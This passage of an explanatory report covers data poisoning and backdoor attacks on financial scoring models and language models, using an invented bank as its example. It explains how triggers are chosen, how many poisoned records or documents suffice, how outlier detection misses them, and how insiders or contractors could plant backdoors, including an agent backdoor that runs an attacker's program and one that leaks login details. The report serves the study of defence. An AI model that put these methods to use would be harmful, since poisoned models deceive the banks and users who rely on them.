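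Alparslan mainly studied tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on other tables and read the user's labelled rows only when they make a prediction. On a table of credit data, adding one falsely labelled copy of the target row changed 3% of one model's correct predictions and 15% of another's, while three copies changed 90% and 73%. On data about Polish companies, one copy changed 65% and 70%. The models' ability to rank the remaining rows, measured by a standard statistic with a maximum of 1, changed by at most 0.001 on average across the 30 tables. However, a single false copy never changed the prediction if the data also contained a genuine duplicate with the correct label. The attacker must also know every field of the target row beforehand, which is realistic for someone submitting his own loan application but harder for a launderer whose record will include features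 computed from his account's recent activity.

### Choosing the records by calculation

An attacker who can choose the contents of records as well as their labels can do more damage with fewer records. In an early attack on spam filters that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. At a bank, someone could make obviously suspicious transfers that otherwise resemble payroll payments, hoping the retrained model will flag real payrolls.

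Later availability attacks work on the two-level problem directly. The attacker starts with some poisoned records, calculates how a small change to each would alter the trained model, makes the changes that increase its error most, and repeats. Researchers have done this for linear regression and neural networks, among other models. The attack may require full knowledge of the model and training data, but an attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data and hope the poisoned records also work on the real one.

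Clean-label targeted attacks are more constrained because somebody else assigns the labels. Vassilev and colleagues list several techniques, of which one relies on influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a target record $x_t$ would change if a training record $x$ counted for slightly more, without any retraining:

$$I(x,x_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(x_t,\theta)^{\top}\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

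$L$ is the loss on a single record. The two $\nabla_\theta$ gradients show how each record's loss changes with the weights, and the matrix $H_\theta$ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. The attacker adjusts $x$ to make $I$ as large as possible. In feature collision, he instead takes an image that people will label correctly and alters it slightly until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. Training then tends to put both in the same class. In gradient alignment, he works out which change in the weights would make the model misclassify the target, then alters his examples so that training on them pushes the weights in that direction.

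Jagielski and colleagues tested some of these methods on groups of images. They let gradient alignment alter up to 500 images, 1% of a standard image dataset, and aimed it at 30 pictures at once. The attack succeeded on 7.2% of targets when they were picked at random from one class and on 13.4% when they resembled each other. In a separate test with mislabelled photographs of faces, influence functions raised the average damage to a small model from 8.4 to 38.6 percentage points, but each attack took 5.4 hours to compute. On a large network, the calculation was too slow to finish, and a faster approximation did worse than plain label flipping.

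Jagielski and colleagues ran the optimised attacks only on images, because tables contain categories and fields that depend on each other. A launderer's monthly total, for example, has to match his payments. But he can get a similar effect more crudely by making harmless payments that resemble the ones he plans to make later. The 201 additions to the freight group are an attack of this kind.

### Poisoning a whole subpopulation

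Jagielski and colleagues define the group under attack by a filter $F$, which is 1 for records in the group and 0 for all others. If $M$ is the clean model and $M_p$ the poisoned one, the target damage is the rise in the group's error rate:

$$\text{target damage} = \Pr[M_p(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1] - \Pr[M(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1]$$

Collateral damage is the same difference for records outside the group. The attacker wants the difference to be large inside the group and close to zero outside it.

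In their experiments, the attacker never saw the training set but had a separate sample of similar data. The attacker either defined a group by hand, such as by education, race and gender, or used an algorithm to sort the sample into clusters, usually 100. The attacker then added records from the chosen group, all with the same wrong label. The researchers measured the damage on new records, which shows that the attack affects the whole group and not only the cases the attacker had seen. The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters in each dataset, with about one poisoned record for every genuine record in the cluster.

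| Data and task | Model | Poisoned records, approx. | Target damage (percentage points) | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCI Adult: does a person earn over $50,000? | Small neural network | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10: what is in the picture? | Small | 121 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace: is the face male or female? | Small | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
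| UTKFace | Large | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB: is the film review positive? | Small | 171 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | Large | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

For the faces and reviews, "small" means that the researchers retrained only the last part of a large network. Of the four datasets, the income data is the closest to what a bank holds. When the attacker doubled the dose, its worst-hit cluster lost 66.7 percentage points. The paper's text gives 48 poisoned records for this result, but by the paper's own definition the number should be about 97.

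These results are for the most vulnerable groups, and a launderer may not be free to choose his group. Groups defined by hand were harder to poison, and the damage averaged 21 points for the worst five in the income data. Even so, an attack of this kind at the doubled dose cut accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%. Knowing the victim's model also helped the attacker. When he formed his clusters with a different network, the damage to the large CIFAR-10 model fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

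*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that groups in the income data differ widely in vulnerability, even under stronger attacks that also alter the records' contents. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) notes that a group's size did not predict its vulnerability in that work, which covered only linear models. In their own 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models were significantly more vulnerable. They attribute this to large models' ability to memorise rare groups, which normally makes them more accurate but also lets them learn a false rule for one group without affecting the others.

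### Why some learners have no defence

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that no automatic defence can protect certain models. They assume that the data falls into $k$ non-overlapping groups and that the model gives each group a single answer, whichever produces fewer errors on that group's labels. The attacker takes the smallest group, which contains at most $n/k$ of the $n$ records, and adds a copy of each of its records with the opposite label. The group now contains equal numbers of both labels. The data would look the same if the copies were genuine and the originals false, so the labels give no basis for choosing the original answer.

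If the smallest group makes up about 1% of 1,000 records, 20 additions are nearly always enough. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result for relabelling, in which the attacker flips more than half of the labels in any group he chooses. The same reasoning applies to the invented bank, but the count changes because its threshold of 0.15 means the attacker needs more than 85% harmless labels instead of more than half.

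The theorem's assumptions leave some room for defence. Methods that classify a record by its nearest neighbours fit it well, but neural networks fit it only roughly. In the experiments, no group fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned records for each genuine one. The theorem also assumes that the defender has only the records and their labels. A bank also knows which analyst closed each alert and which customer made each payment, and it can pay someone to reinvestigate a sample. Jagielski and colleagues accept that a carefully labelled validation set could reveal the attack, provided whoever builds it knows which groups might be affected.

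### Poisoning over several retrainings

The attacker can also spread his records over time. Suppose he adds 60 harmless freight payments each quarter, and assume that the group receives no other new records and the bank keeps all the old ones. Over a year, the group's score falls from 0.30 to 0.23, 0.19, 0.16 and then 0.14. If the bank compares each new model only with the previous one, it sees four modest changes. If it compared the latest model with the one from a year earlier, it would see that the score had more than halved.

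After that, the attacker can stop poisoning the data, because the laundering the model now misses adds more "not suspicious" records at each retraining. If the bank also discards old records, the original 60 suspicious ones eventually disappear without new ones to replace them.

More frequent retraining helps an attacker who is targeting a particular payment or application. With quarterly retraining, he may have to plant his records months before he needs them. Alparslan points out that shorter intervals bring a trained model closer to one that reads its labelled rows each time it makes a prediction, where a false row affects the next prediction. The evidence for gradual poisoning comes mainly from outside finance, such as the retrained industrial detectors that Vassilev and colleagues describe, so estimates of its speed at a bank rely on arithmetic and guesswork.

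### What overall performance figures miss

A bank that tracks the usual performance figures will probably notice an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues say such attacks are usually detectable this way because they make the figures much worse. If the invented bank's model flagged 20,000 harmless validation records where it used to flag 4,000, its accuracy would drop by 8 percentage points, and the analysts would probably complain before anyone calculated the drop.

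The freight attack changes the result for only 40 validation records. Testing this group separately would expose the attack, because the poisoned model catches none of the 12 suspicious records, while a model with the usual miss rate would catch about 11. But the bank would have to think of testing that group. With 20 features of five values each, it could form 4,750 groups from pairs of features and 142,500 from sets of three, and many of these would show poor results by chance.

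The validation labels may also be wrong. If a dishonest analyst is still closing freight alerts when the bank collects its validation records, the 12 suspicious records are labeled "not suspicious". A test then counts the poisoned model as correct when it lets them through, even if the test covers only that group.

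## Backdoors in models that score records

An attacker had to outweigh 60 genuine suspicious records to hide the freight firms. A backdoor lets him avoid most of that work. He picks a pattern that rarely appears in genuine records, teaches the model to score records containing it as harmless, and later adds the pattern to his own payments.

### How a model learns a backdoor

The attacker first gets records into the training data that carry both the trigger and the label he wants. The bank then trains its model as usual. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write the result roughly as

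$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\tau(x_j),y_a;\theta)\right].$$

The first sum is the loss on the $n$ genuine records and the second is the loss on the $m$ poisoned ones. The function $\tau$ adds the trigger to a record, and $y_a$ is the attacker's label.

A model can usually fit both the clean and the poisoned records. Suppose the poisoned records look like laundering in every field except the trigger, but are labelled "not suspicious". Genuine laundering records are labelled "suspicious", so the model can fit both only by letting the trigger override the other fields. A decision tree can do this with an extra branch, and a neural network can do it by giving the trigger enough weight to cancel out the other fields. (Language models can learn backdoors in much the same way, with a phrase as the trigger.) If the poisoned records look harmless,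 the model can fit their labels without using the trigger, so the attacker usually needs more of them.

Clean accuracy stays high because the new rule affects only records with the trigger, and the validation set contains almost none. A rare trigger also reduces the number of records the attacker must add. Suppose only four of the invented bank's 1,000,000 records combine a certain payment type with a certain account type, and one of the four is suspicious. A model that learned this rate exactly would give the combination a score of 0.25. Adding three harmless records would lower the score to 1/7, or about 0.143, which is below the alert threshold. The freight group needed 201 added records. Three is an idealised minimum, since most models won't form a rule from so few records.

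*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was among the first papers to describe backdoors in neural networks. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test data that the firm has never seen. The customer specifies the network's design, so a dishonest firm can't add a second network to detect the backdoor's trigger. But it can find weights that make the one network classify ordinary inputs correctly and misclassify inputs that contain the trigger. The researchers trained a network to read American street signs and to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it had something like a yellow sticky note on it. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

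### What changes in a table of records

A trigger in a table has to respect the limits described earlier, such as fixed categories and fields that depend on each other. Its values also have to be plausible; an age of 200, for example, is obviously false.

Preprocessing, the cleaning and conversion of records before training, can also delete a trigger accidentally. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) converted each city, disease and occupation in health insurance data into its own yes-or-no column for a neural network, then dropped the columns that had little correlation with the size of claims. If an attacker had built a trigger around a city whose column they dropped, the trigger would never have reached the network. Removing duplicates would also reduce 200 identical poisoned records to one. An attacker who doesn't know about these steps can't be sure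 that the trigger will survive.

The attacker also has to be able to use the trigger later. Kühlem and colleagues note that an insurance applicant can misstate his weight a little, but a false age would invalidate the contract. They therefore used combinations of ordinary attributes as triggers, such as a disease, a city and an occupation. Someone who already has all three attributes doesn't need to add anything to his application. The researchers concede that the line between backdoors and attacks without a trigger is unclear in this case. For such people, the attack is arguably subpopulation poisoning of a very small group.

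### Two insurance datasets with opposite results

Kühlem and colleagues, most of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, tested a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree model on public data. A gradient-boosted tree model is a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

They first trained both models on 11,123 health-insurance records to predict how much each person would claim. They then added records of smokers with diabetes who had supposedly claimed little. Adding one such record (0.009% of the training data) halved the predicted claim for that record. To test whether the models had learned the pattern and not just the record, they kept the pattern in 20 test records and changed most of the other fields. The median prediction for these also fell quickly. The models' overall error hardly changed at any point, up to the maximum of 30 added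 records (0.27%).

The same approach mostly failed on car-insurance fraud. The training set had 12,335 claims, about 6% of them fraudulent. In most cases, the researchers had to add at least 200 identical copies of a record (1.6% of the training set) before the models classified even that record as honest. For one trigger, which included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data, 40 copies were enough to fool the neural network about the copied record, but fooling it about variants of that record took more than 200. When the researchers varied the added records to make them less conspicuous, two of the three triggers failed on both models even after 1,000 additions, and the third affected only the neural network, unreliably. The models' overall performance stayed the same throughout.

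Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the attack was harder on the fraud models than on the health claims models because the fraud data had more fields and fewer useful rare values, and because the fraud models were simpler. The neural network for fraud had 701 adjustable weights, compared with 52,291 for health claims. Making the tree-based fraud models much more complex made the attack far easier. But shrinking the health claims network made no apparent difference, so complexity is only part of the explanation.

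They also mention tuning the fraud models to miss as few frauds as possible, and the settings they list suggest that this mattered a good deal. The tree model counted each fraud about 60 times as heavily as each honest claim, so an attacker needs about 60 poisoned records to offset one genuine fraud that resembles them. The invented bank's threshold of 0.15 gives it weaker protection of the same kind, since the attacker needs only 5.7 harmless records to offset each suspicious one. The insurance model's caution also led it to wrongly flag 639 of the 1,450 honest claims in the test set.

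### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Some transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are designed for tables. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, attacked three of them, along with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. The attacks barely changed the models' accuracy on clean data, which was only 66% to 67% for a set of 589,000 loans and 76% to 99% for the other public datasets, which covered forest types, particle physics and astronomy.

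The simplest trigger set one numerical field to a value 10% beyond its normal range. With 3% of the training records poisoned, the transformers put nearly all triggered records in the attacker's chosen class, with one exception, whichever field held the trigger. A bank could catch this trigger by checking that values are within range, so Pleiter and colleagues also tried setting three influential fields to their most common values, a combination that no clean record contained. This attack succeeded almost every time in most of the tests, again with at most 3% of the records poisoned. The lowest average success rate among the transformers was 90%, and XGBoost was no safer overall.

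A clean-label version of the attack, in which the attacker added an out-of-range value only to records already in his chosen class, usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. It needed about twice the original attack's poison rate on the loan data, and 121 poisoned records instead of 37 against one transformer on the forest data.

Some of these success rates overstate the backdoor's effect. On the particle-physics data, even the clean model assigned most records with the trigger made of common values to the attacker's class. As described earlier, an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the clean model's result.

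### CatBack

Tajalli and colleagues found that common values work badly as a trigger on some tables. Their attack, CatBack, calculates the trigger instead. It converts each category into a number between 0 and 1 according to how common it is, so a currency can be used in calculations like an amount. The attacker then trains his own model and searches for one set of changes that, added to any record, moves the model's prediction towards the class he chose. A penalty keeps the altered records close to the most common values. He limits every field to its valid range, rounds each category to a real one and converts the table back to its original form. He applies the same changes to every poisoned record, but the altered records still differ from one another because the originals did.

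The table shows results on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The attacker wanted the model to answer "yes" and poisoned 2% of the training records, or about 520. Of the two simpler triggers, one set fields to common values, as Pleiter and colleagues had done, and the other set them to random valid values.

| Model | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with CatBack | Attack success, CatBack | Attack success, common values | Attack success, random values |
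|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 85.18% | 85.20% | 99.5% | 18.6% | 100.0% |
| FT-Transformer | 86.40% | 86.35% | 99.6% | 15.2% | 86.8% |
| SAINT | 86.37% | 85.74% | 93.4% | 17.5% | 87.8% |
| TabNet | 85.52% | 86.04% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 53.0% |

Calculating the trigger helped most against the neural networks. XGBoost learned random trigger values just as well as calculated ones, so an attacker may not need a sophisticated trigger against the tree-based models that are common in industry. Tajalli and colleagues used a different model, TabNet, to calculate the CatBack trigger for XGBoost, so the attacker did not need to know which model the victim would use.

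Across five datasets, CatBack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests with a poison rate of 1%. At 2%, it worked at least 97% of the time on models trained by Google's automated service, Vertex AI, which gave no warning. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the data, the success rate was 88–95% on the census table but dropped to 52–83% on a smaller table of bank-marketing records.

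The dataset closest to payment monitoring has 284,807 card transactions, of which about 0.2% are fraudulent. At a poison rate of 1%, XGBoost classified 99.9% of triggered records as honest. But the paper's definition of attack success does not exclude transactions that were already honest. If the test included them, a clean model would have scored about 99.8%. The attack also made transactions look fraudulent 99.9% of the time, which is better evidence that the backdoor works but less useful to a fraudster. A poison rate of 1% is also high for this dataset, because it means several times as many poisoned records as genuine frauds.

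The attacks would also succeed less often against the invented bank than they did in these tests. In a test with two classes, an attack normally counts as a success once the model gives the attacker's class the higher probability. If a trigger lowered a laundering payment's score from 0.90 to 0.30, the attack would count as a success in such a test, but the bank would still raise an alert.

### Why outlier detection missed the poisoned records

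A bank might try to find poisoned records by searching for unusual ones. Tajalli and colleagues tested two common methods on the census training data, which had 520 poisoned records and 25,528 clean ones. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. DBSCAN groups records that lie close together and flags those that fit no group.

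| Method | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |

The isolation forest and DBSCAN both did worse than chance. A random sample of 520 records would have contained about ten poisoned ones, but the isolation forest found none. An analyst checking DBSCAN's flags would have had to read about 152 records for each poisoned one, compared with 50 in a random sample. This is probably because CatBack's penalty moves the poisoned records towards common values, which makes them look more ordinary than real people's records.

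On the forest data, which contained 9,296 poisoned records, the isolation forest again found none. DBSCAN did somewhat better than chance there, flagging 2,123 poisoned records and 63,079 clean ones.

Retraining may weaken the backdoor in some models. To imitate changes in customers' behaviour, Tajalli and colleagues altered a quarter of the columns in some of the census training records and retrained the models. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 19% in TabNet but rose from 93% to 99% in SAINT. A bank that retrains its model every three months therefore can't assume that an old backdoor has disappeared.

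### Poisoned examples supplied at the time of use

Tabular foundation models can pick up a backdoor without being retrained, because they read labelled example rows whenever they make a prediction. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, gave two such models 2,000 rows of network traffic and had them distinguish attacks from normal use. Ten of the rows (0.5%) contained a planted trigger and were labelled as normal. The models then classified 95.9% and 99.7% of malicious traffic with the same trigger as normal. On a second traffic dataset, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Even with 20% of the rows poisoned, both models classified more than 99.8% of ordinary traffic correctly on the first dataset.

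The main trigger was deliberately crude. It set the chosen fields to 10 on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a simple range check would probably catch it. The researchers also describe subtler triggers but give no separate results for them. XGBoost's attack success rate was zero because they trained it on clean rows, so the result doesn't show how well it resists poisoning.

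In a more restricted attack, Nassiri and colleagues could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the models received. They chose rows that closely resembled the opposite class for up to 20% of the examples, but accuracy did not fall consistently. Other ways of choosing rows might work better. Still, if the invented bank used such a model, it should probably worry about who can edit the example rows and their labels before it worries about who selects them.

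### Using explanations to choose a trigger

An outsider who can't assign labels has to plant the trigger in examples that really are harmless. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for malware detectors, which often learn from files on shared public platforms. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger, and the platform's antivirus tools correctly label them as harmless. The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware.

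Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose the trigger. SHAP divides a model's output among the features that produced it. For a detector, a positive SHAP value pushes a file towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". The values add up to the model's output in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of malware. Lowering one of the invented bank's scores from 0.22 to 0.15 changes its log-odds by about −0.47.

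An attacker can use SHAP values in two ways. He can look for features whose SHAP values add up to nearly zero across the dataset, which don't push the model strongly towards either verdict, and pick rare values for them so that few genuine files dilute the effect of his. Or he can choose features that already point strongly towards "harmless" and give them common values, so that his files blend in with genuine ones. Severi and colleagues used only feature values that occur in real harmless files. They also built a tool that adds a trigger to a Windows program without breaking it, and adapted existing methods for PDFs and Android apps.

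They report high success rates in a range of scenarios, including some where the attacker had limited data or didn't know the type of model. The poison was also hard to find because harmless software is so varied. Payments are varied too. The invented bank might show its analysts which fields raised or lowered each score, which would help them investigate, but a dishonest analyst could use it to choose a trigger.

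### Who could carry out these attacks

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can both write and label records, but a bank customer can only write them. In the earlier example, a customer with ten accounts added 600 payments a quarter. At that rate, he would need more than four years to supply 1% of the invented bank's records. Fewer may be enough, as with the health-insurance models, but none of these studies shows how many he would need in a table of 1,000,000 payments.

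The malware attack is the closest to what a bank customer could do. He could make harmless payments that contain the trigger, and if they raised no alert, they would enter the training data as "not suspicious". But he can choose only some of the fields, such as the amount, the time and the recipient. He can influence the totals and averages that the bank computes from his account, but he may not know their exact values. He also can't see the model's scores, so he has to guess which fields matter and has little chance to test his trigger.

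An analyst controls labels but not the contents of payments. If she works with a customer, together they have most of the powers the experiments assume. He makes payments that look like laundering and contain the trigger, and she closes the alerts as harmless. Neither needs access to the model or the database.

A database engineer may be able to alter any field or label in the training data, which is close to what CatBack assumes. Using the attack may also require an engineer who can edit live records, because CatBack can change any column, including race and family relationship in the census data, and an applicant can't change those without lying.

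Insurance brokers fill in applications and may know something about how the insurer processes them. But the label in the health experiment was the amount a customer later claimed, which a broker doesn't normally decide. A broker would need help from the customer or from someone with access to claims records. Kühlem and colleagues consider the risk from outsiders relatively low for the internal models they studied, mainly because insurers guard their training data, but they think insiders could attack fairly easily.

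What a vendor can tamper with depends on what it supplies. A company that sells ownership records could plant the same unusual value in both the training data and live records, but it doesn't label payments. A company that trains the model for the bank has all the powers Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker would have. It can change records, labels and weights, and the bank might see only a finished model that passes its accuracy test.

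## Poisoning language models

The trigger for a backdoor in a payment model must consist of values that fit into fixed fields. A document reader takes free text, so its trigger can be a phrase, a tone or even the length of a file. An attacker also has more chances to plant the backdoor. The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on sample instructions with good answers, and then trains it again on people's preferences between pairs of answers. After delivery, an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the invented bank's own fine-tuning or its policy library.

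### Poisoning the pretraining text

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to insert 260 million poisoned tokens to target a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the share matters.

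The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, running each setup with three random seeds.

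The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing, which is how hard the text is to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

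The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

To test whether this held beyond gibberish, Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions, so the researchers could resume its training from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. On eight standard tests, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model.

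The backdoor faded slowly when the researchers continued training Pythia on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why the speed varied.

### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

As with the freight firms, the attacker has to outweigh only the genuine examples that resemble his own, however large the rest of the training set is. A rare trigger doesn't appear in the clean text at all, so there are no genuine examples to outweigh, and another billion tokens of clean text would not add any. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that occurs.

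Models learn in batches, adjusting their weights once after each group of examples. The researchers noticed one exception, which was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more poison into each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. This helps an attacker on the web, because 250 documents scattered through a huge training set will mostly fall into different batches.

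A model's overall quality does depend on the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining text and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. They found approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They did not test backdoors. The difference makes sense because general corruption concerns the same material as the clean text, and more clean text can outweigh it. An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything therefore has to write more as training sets grow. If he only wants a reaction to one rare phrase, he may not.

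The argument weakens if the trigger is common. Suppose an attacker wanted the bank's document reader to approve any file that mentions a family trust. The pretraining text contains many ordinary discussions of family trusts, and the attacker's poisoned text would have to compete with them.

### Behaviours that take more than 250 documents

A model can easily learn to write gibberish, but that behaviour is of little use to a launderer. Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the finding doesn't establish whether 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

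Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents.

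Some of the poisoned documents were transcripts in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. The prose worked much better. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts after training on prose, compared with 3.2% after training on transcripts. The model trained on prose issued the command in 50.9% of individual attempts. A rare string of symbols was a weaker trigger, with rates of 10.5% for at least one success in 32 attempts and 1.8% for individual attempts.

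But the attack never succeeded in the five runs that used only 250 documents. The number of documents also did not predict the result across models. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the success rates in 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. These were single runs, and the results are very noisy. At the full dose, three runs of the same large model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the gibberish experiment, so their results don't contradict it, but they do suggest that the figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour and not to backdoors in general.

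The success of plain prose is probably the more worrying result for a bank. By analogy, someone might publish articles stating that companies with a certain type of licence are exempt from ownership checks, hoping that a future document reader acts on the claim. None of these studies tested a false compliance rule. The articles would also have to get past the developer's filtering, although Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues consider public discussion pages a feasible way to get poisoned text into training data (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026).

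### Poisoned instructions

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and fewer people can write to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that it made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

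$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit similarly well.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. When they lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. The bank, or whoever fine-tunes the model for it, chooses the learning rate for other reasons and without the attacker's knowledge.

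Later studies tested other triggers and behaviours. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, so a poisoned file need not contain unusual words. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions in an emotional style, such as a hostile and impatient one, without changing their meaning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) examines a backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send out the user's login details alongside its normal work from a chosen year onwards.

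| Fine-tuning study | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 | Similar threshold in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
| Souly and colleagues (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Switching to German | 50–90 | Success rate above 80% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Giving the attacker's answer to inputs of a certain length | 90 | Average success rate of 91% |
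| Liu and colleagues | Giving the attacker's answer to emotional instructions | 364 | Success rate above 98% on the main models |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Issuing a hidden command | 750–1,000 | No success below 750, frequent success from about 1,000 |

The numbers differ by a factor of about 20. The behaviours differ in difficulty, and the models, training settings and definitions of success also vary, so a bank can't use the table to work out how many poisoned examples would corrupt its own model. Liu and colleagues' figure of 364 was 1% of their training set, and they did not look for a minimum.

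Pallakonda and colleagues made 161 training runs to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. Attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples never worked, even at high shares. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A bank monitoring the loss during fine-tuning would have seen nothing unusual in any of the four.

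They also found that the clean examples helped the attacker. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models almost never issued the hidden command without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27 models. The other 20 issued the command more often on ordinary requests, which would make the backdoor easier to find.

Suppose the invented bank fine-tunes its document reader on 20,000 old files and hires a contractor to write the answers it learns from. One of the contractor's workers handles 2,000 of the files. He could plant 90 poisoned examples by changing the answer to "approve" in files that share an unusual phrase. If the attack needed 1,000 examples, he would have to corrupt half of his work. A random 5% check would find four or five of the 90 on average, but a supervisor might take them for mistakes. A customer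 would find the attack harder because he doesn't write the answers.

### Poisoned preferences

After instruction fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A common next step is to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y^-$ is the rejected one, the reward model $r$ estimates

$$\Pr(y^+\text{ preferred to }y^-)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

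where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to 88%. Training raises this probability for the pairs in the dataset. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, often with a method called PPO. Another method, DPO, adjusts the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model.

To poison this stage, an attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers whenever the prompt contains a chosen trigger. The reward model then learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present. At the invented bank, analysts might choose between two draft recommendations for the same file, and the bank might later train on their choices. A dishonest analyst could choose the more lenient draft whenever a certain company formation agent appears in the file. Nobody could confidently call any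 single choice wrong, since both drafts may be defensible.

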